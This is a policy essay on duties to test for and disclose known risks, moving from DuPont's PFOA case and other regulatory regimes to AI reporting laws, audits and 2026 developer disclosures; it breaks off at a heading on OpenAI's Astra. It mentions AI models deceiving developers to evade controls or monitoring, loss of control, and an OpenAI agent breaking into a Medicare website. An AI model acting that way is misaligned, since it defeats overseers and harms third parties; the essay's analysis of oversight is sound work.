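In 1997 the EPA used the plant's waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 data. The agency therefore accused the company of failing both to volunteer what it knew and to provide it when asked.

DuPont faced a maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the 1981 data alone, based on the highest daily fine over nearly 20 years. In December 2005 it settled that charge and seven others for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects. The EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any environmental statute. DuPont admitted no guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

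The EPA accepted so much less than the maximum because it might have lost on two points, though it expected to win on both. DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data merely confirmed animal studies it had already submitted. If the judge had agreed that the missing data did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the maximum for that charge would have fallen to $6.1 million. If the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, it would have fallen to $16.6 million.

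The penalty comes to about half a million dollars for each year of silence. A company with a profitable chemical might well have accepted that price in 1981, especially if it thought nobody would find the documents. Enforcement also depended on outsiders, since the EPA discovered the missing data only because residents had sued.

The EPA says that section 8(e) reports increased significantly after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004, as did voluntary reports about lesser risks. That suggests the case frightened companies that already had data into reporting it. But the agency gives no figures, and a count of reports can't show whether companies also became more reluctant to run studies. DuPont kept sampling water and blood while the reporting duty was in force, although it may have done so because it expected to keep the results private. The settlement for hiding results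 also required DuPont to pay for new research into whether nine of its products break down into PFOA.

### Lead paint and the seller who never tested

A 1992 US law similarly requires anyone selling a home built before 1978 to tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports they have. It doesn't require them to test for lead. A seller who paid for an inspection that found lead must disclose it, but one who never had an inspection can truthfully tick a box saying she knows of none.

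Not testing a house for lead does less harm than not testing would have done at DuPont, because buyers of old houses can protect themselves. The seller must give them a government pamphlet about lead and normally ten days to arrange their own inspection. Residents near the DuPont plant had no comparable warning to test their water for PFOA. Tenants have less protection than buyers, because landlords must disclose what they know but need not allow ten days for an inspection. A landlord who has never tested can therefore let a flat to a family with a toddler and give them only the general warning about lead.

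### When does a software maker become aware?

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report once they become aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For an exploited flaw, its final report is due two weeks after there is a fix, and for a severe incident, a month after the notification. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a portal that opened on the day the duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). They must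 also inform affected users.

The reporting deadline runs from when a manufacturer "becomes aware". The Commission explained when this happens in non-binding guidance adopted in July 2026. As Jones Day (2026) summarises it, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A vague rumour is therefore not enough. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the manufacturer must carry out the assessment as soon as possible, so it can't postpone it to gain time. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the deadline just as the manufacturer's own monitoring can.

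In its published answers to manufacturers' questions, the European Commission lists ways they might learn of an attack, such as watching criminal forums, but says the reporting duty requires none of them. Manufacturers also need not search their old products for attacks, although they must report any they learn of.

The Act also avoids penalising routine security tests. If a laboratory finds a flaw for the manufacturer and there is no reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, the manufacturer can choose whether to report it. This exemption would not cover a test that uncovered an attack. Firms can therefore look for weaknesses without having to report each one to the authorities, and fewer people know about a flaw before there is a fix.

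From 11 December 2027, a separate duty will make it harder for manufacturers to stay ignorant. They will have to test products regularly for as long as they support them, and revise the tests as new threats appear, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They will also need a contact point where outsiders can report flaws. Until then, a manufacturer that watches for attacks has more to report than a competitor that doesn't.

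Proving that a report was late may be difficult. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the portal does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so manufacturers have to show this from their own records. The duty is less than a month old, so it is too soon for anyone to have measured its effect.

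### Treating a firm as though it had asked

American consumer product law deals more directly with firms that ignore warning signs. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Under its regulations, the Commission treats a company as knowing whatever it would have known if it had taken due care to check whether complaints were true. This imputed knowledge goes further than the blind-eye knowledge Lord Clyde described in the *Star Sea* case, because the regulator does not have to show that anyone at the company suspected a problem.

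When a regulator tries to prove imputed knowledge, the company's state of mind matters much less than the information it received. The regulator first establishes what that information was, usually from complaints, returned goods, warranty claims and lawsuits. It then asks whether the employee who received the information could have been expected to see its importance. The regulations normally allow five days for the information to reach a senior official and ten working days to investigate. Finally, the regulator works out what a reasonable investigation would have found, for example by examining the returned products itself.

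In 1998 a company trading as Aroma Housewares received more than 20 complaints that its juicers had shattered, throwing out pieces of plastic and sharp metal. It did not report them until November. A court fined it $300,000 for the delay, and a federal appeals court upheld the penalty in *United States v Mirama Enterprises* (2004). The complaints already pointed to a possible danger, so the company could not excuse its delay by saying it had not yet worked out why the juicers broke.

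However, a reasonable firm needs some clue to follow up. A heater company with no complaints or test results may have nothing to investigate, particularly if the danger takes years to appear. A firm might even make itself hard to contact so that it receives fewer complaints.

Courts and regulators may also judge firms unfairly because they already know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group of people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three quarters thought the flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants learned that the flood had happened, and more than half judged the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Earlier complaints to a company may look equally damning after a fire. This risk gives companies a reason to report nearly everything, which may bury the serious warnings.

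The EPA's guidance on section 8(e) covers both information a company actually knows and information that a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to have. A chemical company can therefore violate section 8(e) by ignoring a report it already has, but the section does not require it to commission one.

### Requiring the test

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Its laboratory had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A duty to disclose known risks would not have helped them, because the company had no bad result to report. American law did not require a safety test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied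 that it contained alcohol.

In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drug also works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer has to prove what a company knew or should have known, since a company that hasn't run the tests can't sell the drug. Chemical companies face no such general rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to decide which substances they must test and then require the tests.

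Testing requirements can keep useful products off the market as well as dangerous ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He blamed the law for most of the fall, but critics have pointed out that new drugs also became scarcer in other countries.

A required test also leaves open how hard the firm looks. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true risk p could still be as high as

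p ≈ 3/n

at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean result in 3,000 patients is therefore compatible with a risk of one in 1,000, or 1,000 injuries once a million people have taken the drug. The choice of patients, the length of the trial and the treatment used for comparison also affect what a company is likely to find.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed the required tests in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. A later trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, compared it with a placebo and showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Merck had met the duty to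 test before selling, but a trial designed to measure the danger to the heart might have given an answer years earlier.

Doctors may also never hear about results that companies give to the regulator. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) traced 74 studies that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Among the other 36 studies, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three were published as negative. A 2007 law required many trial sponsors to post their results on a public website by a deadline. But *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials.

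### Going easier on firms that look and tell

A safe harbour protects those who test or report in good faith from some penalties. Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has provided one for companies that find their own violations of environmental law. How a company learned of the violation affects how much protection it gets.

| How the company found the violation | Cut in the punitive part of the penalty |
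|---|---|
| Through an audit or a system for checking compliance | 100% |
| By chance, or without a systematic search | 75% |
| Through monitoring that the law already required | None |

The company must normally report the violation within 21 days and fix it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Like Kronman, the agency wants to reward people for seeking information, but it does so only if they disclose what they find.

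Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, explain why companies need such encouragement. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that one factory in five has a hidden leak that will do £100,000 of harm unless someone repairs it. An audit costs £5,000 and a repair £30,000, so auditing and repairing costs £11,000 per factory on average and prevents £20,000 of harm. The regulator can also fine a factory for the time it was leaking before the repair. It has a one in ten chance of discovering a leak at a factory that hasn't audited. At a factory that has, the chance is one in two, because inspectors can demand the audit report. If the fine is F, staying ignorant costs a factory

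0.2 × 0.1 × F = 0.02F

on average, while auditing and repairing costs

£11,000 + 0.2 × 0.5 × F = £11,000 + 0.1F.

Auditing always costs more than staying ignorant, and a higher fine widens the gap. Lowering the fine for everyone doesn't solve the problem either, because ignorance is still cheaper and factories have less reason to prevent leaks. If the regulator instead waives the fine for factories that audit, report and repair, auditing costs £11,000, but with a fine of £100,000, ignorance still costs only £2,000. The waiver makes auditing cheaper only if the fine for other factories exceeds £550,000, or if inspectors catch more of them.

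Pfaff and Sanchirico conclude that fines should depend on how hard a company investigated. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging it by how the violation came to light and whether the company disclosed and fixed it.

In 1991, the EPA invited chemical companies, many of which had failed to submit studies under section 8(e), to search their files and hand over what they found. They would pay a fixed sum for each late study, $15,000 if it concerned effects on humans and usually $6,000 otherwise, up to $1 million per company. Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. The programme was a success, but the response also showed how widely companies had ignored the original duty.

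Capping the penalty brought in thousands of studies. DuPont took part and settled its violations under the programme in 1996, but the EPA still did not receive the company's most important study, the 1981 data on pregnant workers. The deal also made DuPont harder to punish later. The company claimed that the EPA had waived its right to act over unreported contamination, and the judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents. The EPA agreed to seek no penalty for the water results for any period after the 1996 settlement.

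The same doubt applies to the Audit Policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found by ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. The data don't show whether companies are finding mostly small problems or reporting those and keeping quiet about larger ones.

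*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the factory example, in which a waiver does little unless staying ignorant is also risky.

Reporting violations may also make a firm less likely to be inspected soon afterwards. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found this pattern in records of American hazardous waste facilities. The benefit was larger for facilities with poor compliance records, so a company could report a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a worse one.

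Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators inspected self-reporting facilities less. Those facilities went on to comply better and have fewer accidental releases of pollution than similar facilities that had not reported, so the inspectors' trust seems justified on average. Reporting may not have caused the improvement, since managers who had already decided to clean up would also be more likely to report.

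American aviation has a safe harbour for individuals. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

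The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects safety reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

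People have sent in more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust the system. Its effect on the number of crashes is harder to measure, because many other things have made flying safer since 1976. The reports can't show how often a problem occurs either, since nobody knows how many people stay silent. Reporters usually know about the danger already, often because they were in the cockpit when something went wrong. The system encourages them to share what they have seen, but it gives an airline no particular reason to look for dangers nobody has noticed.

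## What must AI developers report about dangerous capabilities, and what starts the duty?

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Its testers switch off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse, then ask it about the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail. Virologists mark the answers. If the model does about as well as an experienced virologist, the developer has found a dangerous capability.

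Like the heater company, the developer made the product and paid for the test. But most of the people a virus could kill will never have used the model, and nobody can identify them in advance. Laws on AI reporting therefore require developers to give the information to officials or the public.

The United States had a federal reporting rule for AI developers for a little over a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from genetic sequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the order as requiring developers to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.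 The order did not require developers to run those tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Four newer laws now cover, or will soon cover, the largest developers.

| Law | Must the developer test? | What starts a duty to report? | Who receives the report? | What protects those who report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes, if the model poses a systemic risk | Reaching a level of computing power, releasing a model, or a serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Confidentiality, and EU whistleblower law |
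| California's SB 53 | Only as its own published framework provides | Releasing a model, a quarterly deadline, or discovering an incident | The public on release; otherwise the state emergency office | Redaction, confidentiality, and protection for safety staff |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but a reasonable belief in an incident is enough | The public on release; otherwise an office in the financial regulator | Redaction and confidentiality |
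| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | As in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | The public on release; otherwise the state emergency agency, and for incidents also the Attorney General | Internal channels for whistleblowers |

### The European Union requires the test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A separate article gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold, or once it is clear that it will. A developer knows how much computing power it is using long before it knows what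 the model can do, so it can't avoid this notification by choosing not to look for dangers.

The Code of Practice sets out in more detail what developers should do. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time they release the model. With some exceptions, they must also have independent outside evaluators test it. If the developer in the example runs its virus evaluation in March and releases the model in June, the AI Office should have the result by June.

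The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a formal request. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to combining a required test with a report to an authority that can stop sales. However, the Commission has had these powers for only two months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

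### California makes developers keep their own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

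A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, how it uses outside assessors, and what it does about bad results. The Act lists no particular tests, but the developer must comply with its own framework. If it promises there to run a virus evaluation before every release, skipping one breaks the law. A developer that would rather know less can promise less testing, either in the original framework or by amending it, but it must publish any amended version with a justification within 30 days.

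A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as a release, so a developer can get an independent opinion without having to publish straight away. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The word "any" creates a weakness like that of the 2023 order, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the framework to cover risks from internal use.

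The Act also forbids developers to mislead, so one with the March result could not announce that its model would be no use to a bioterrorist. A developer that had avoided the test might make the same announcement sincerely, but the Act excuses a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable.

Under SB 53, developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and their confidential reports are exempt from public records requests. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report evidence of a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. However, SB 53 does not stop the state from using a company's report against it.

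The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be about $600 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The Act does not let officials block a release because of a report's contents.

### What New York and Illinois add

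New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses most of the same definitions. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a deadline that Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Both states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

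The two states also differ on when the reporting period starts. In California, it runs from "discovering" the incident. In New York, it starts either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A New York developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't let a manufacturer ignore many complaints. But this second trigger applies only once the developer has learned the facts, and it doesn't require the developer to look for them.

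New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Earlier drafts required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version does neither.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours to both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, a requirement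 that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first.

The audit makes a good framework more credible, because an auditor could catch a developer that promised a virus evaluation and never ran it. But it checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

### Why incidents are easier to cover than capabilities

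The state laws distinguish between what a model can do and what has already gone wrong. A "critical safety incident" can be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights that causes death or bodily injury. An incident can qualify without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

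Even that kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise every test that provoked deception could start a reporting deadline, and developers would have a reason to run fewer tests. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets manufacturers decide whether to report flaws that have been found only in a laboratory. But this means a dangerous test result can stay private for months.

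The next table shows when a large developer would have to tell anyone about the virus capability under SB 53.

| What happens | When must it report? |
|---|---|
| A test in March shows that the model could help a beginner make a virus, and the developer releases the model in June | In June, in a published summary |
| It cancels the release but uses the model for its own research | In its next confidential summary, if it has assessed a catastrophic risk from that use |
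| It cancels the release and shelves the model | Probably never |
| A thief copies the weights, but nobody has been hurt | Not as a critical incident |
| Someone uses the model to make the virus, and many people die | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger |

The theft is the most worrying case because the developer knows that a criminal has a model that can help make a virus, but SB 53 does not require an incident report until someone is injured. Other laws on data breaches or national security might apply, and a sensible company would call the police anyway.

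Lawmakers have a reason to treat incidents more strictly than capabilities. An incident usually has a date and visible effects, while a capability is a matter of degree, and what testers find depends on how hard they try. A vague duty to report capabilities could lead cautious companies to report everything and others to report nothing. But an early report is more useful. If health officials hear about the virus result in March, they can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to check suspicious orders before anyone can misuse the model.

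### Letting developers tell only people they trust

Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that developers may also fear lawsuits, bad publicity and giving secrets to competitors.

Kolt and colleagues propose limiting who receives each kind of information. Details of how a developer trained its model would go only to government. Information about dangers and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only if those developers contribute information themselves. The virus result might go to biosecurity officials but not to every agency, and rivals could receive it without the developer's name. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would also protect developers from liability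 arising from reporting and penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting.

These measures make reporting a dangerous capability less damaging to a developer, but they do less to encourage it to test for one. Even if the virus result stayed out of the news, it might force the company to delay a profitable release. Anonymity is also hard to preserve when so few companies can build such models, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it ran. Sharing results with rivals could encourage testing, however, because once one developer has reported the virus result, others with similar models would find it hard to claim that they had no reason to check.

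Another proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. For AI, a government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the serious ones to agencies and companies that could prepare defences. Developers would have less reason to fear immediate publicity, and staying silent would benefit them less because outside researchers could report the same capability.

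The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because a software maker can usually fix a flaw with an update. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably remove information about biological viruses from every copy. The early warning would still be useful, but mainly for protecting the rest of society.

### Asking about models that stay inside the company

Developers use some of their most capable models internally, often for AI research, before releasing them or without releasing them at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. It proposes that developers report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Each report would cover how the internal models'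 capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards the developer has and how it has tested them, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews.

Charnock and colleagues accept that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. They would therefore limit the public version to a summary and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Another advantage of their approach is that developers must answer set questions at set times. A developer that must explain how it tested its safeguards has to describe a test, admit that it ran none, or lie, so having no results doesn't excuse it from answering.

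Developers could still lie, because outsiders would struggle to check their answers. Charnock and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. DuPont's incomplete reply to the EPA also left a written record, but it took an outsider to expose the omission.

### Sending someone in to look

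A developer may prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities, but an outsider could do it instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own measures instead of checking those the company prefers. The board would see the full report, while the public might see a shorter version.

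Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Until audits go beyond that level, a company determined to hide the virus result might still succeed.

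An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason not to look too hard, because it might lose next year's contract. Payment is the most important problem to fix, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want a body that checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

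Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose placing evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same work. The evaluators could read logs, question staff and follow up anything odd. A developer could still leave the virus evaluation out of its plans, but the evaluators could ask why. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, earlier proposed that government send its own auditors, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

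Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to government if nobody acted. Developers may worry that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or illegal, so they and the evaluators would agree beforehand on access, confidentiality and legal protection.

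So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have each hosted evaluators for one short trial, and the heads of both companies have promised more. In the OpenAI trial, which investigated an incident, the evaluators could not query the model involved. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, a developer can decide how much they see and when they leave. The government inspectors that Wasil and colleagues describe would be harder to send away, but the government would have to find enough people with the right skills.

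### Safe harbours for evaluators

Outside researchers also test AI models without an invitation. Someone who tries to make a public model explain how to grow a virus may break its terms of use, lose their account or be threatened with legal action, even if they intend to report the result responsibly. Brundage and colleagues call for "targeted safe harbors" that would protect researchers and auditors who work in good faith. Auditors would also have to follow established good practice to be protected.

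They add that such protection should not create a gap in liability. A safe harbour for testing could cover a researcher who finds the virus capability and reports it privately, but not one who publishes the instructions. A safe harbour for developers needs a similar limit. If a company were immune from lawsuits over every danger it had reported, it could report the March result, release the model without safeguards and leave the victims with no claim. It would be better to protect the company from penalties for running the test and sharing the result, but hold it responsible for what it does next. The EPA's Audit Policy similarly requires companies to fix the violations they report.

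### Could federal law displace the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that does so as of early October 2026. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, although developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports.

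### Is a compulsory safety report compelled speech?

The same executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to disclose information. The amendment also restricts laws that compel speech. Companies have free-speech rights, although they can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

Courts are fairly lenient about simple commercial facts. In *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services mention that losing clients might still owe costs. A state may generally require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. The case against AI disclosure laws is that they ask for more than this:

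1. A developer's framework has to explain how it judges which capabilities could be catastrophic and what to do about them, and these are disputed matters of opinion.
2. A law that compels people to give opinions on disputed matters must normally be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.
3. The state could protect the public without compelling opinions, for example by testing models itself.

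So a duty to publish a framework is unconstitutional.

Two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v Bonta* (2024), it took a similar view of a law requiring online services to report on how they might expose children to harmful content. Those reports were meant for officials, not the public, so a reporting law may not survive a challenge just because the reports are confidential.

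The most direct challenge to an AI disclosure law is to a different California law, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

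Defenders of these laws can answer that the social media cases concerned companies' opinions about other people's lawful speech, where a reporting duty could pressure companies to remove that speech. A virus evaluation instead measures what a product can do. Drug and chemical companies have had to report comparable facts for decades, and if the objection applied to every report about danger, it would also threaten the laws requiring those reports. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own thresholds, so it doesn't force anyone to endorse the state's view of which risks are serious.

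This reply works well for incident reports and test results, but it is less convincing for the parts of a framework in which a developer must explain and justify its judgements. A court might uphold the first kind of duty and strike down the second. That would be a problem for California, because its duty to test depends on what developers promise in their frameworks. The legislature could instead specify the tests itself. Requiring a company to run a virus evaluation regulates conduct rather than speech, so the free-speech objection would be much weaker.

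## What have AI developers disclosed, and how did they come to know it?

AI developers have already told the public a good deal about the dangers of their models, even as courts and legislatures argue over what developers must report. The table shows who found the danger, why they were looking, who outside the company heard first, and how long it took for three disclosures from 2026.

| What the company disclosed | Who found it | Why they were looking | Who outside heard first | Time from finding to telling |
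|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 could help capable attackers develop biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic's staff and outside experts | The company's own safety policy called for tests | Outside testers | It told the public when it released the model |
| OpenAI's Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI's staff, with expert assessments | The company's own safety policy called for tests | A news site, then the public the same day | Less than a day |
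| An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare website | OpenAI's security team | It was searching old test records after another break-in | The agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a report of more than 300 pages on how the company tested both forms.

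Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the higher threshold, which is the ability to replace the few experts who could develop a new weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

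The strongest evidence of expert-level ability came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in plant disease. However, this comparison involved only three teams of each kind. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise couldn't measure the time saved because all six teams used the model.

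Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. Outsiders, including biological defence specialists from Deloitte, also took part, so some people outside the company knew about the model's abilities before the public did. The company's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic wrote that policy voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the tests were partly chosen and partly required.

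Anthropic said that a determined and sophisticated state attacker might have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left that out. Still, a warning that a model can do the work of rare experts also serves as advertising, and in the same report Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it has ever trained.

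### OpenAI's warning about Astra

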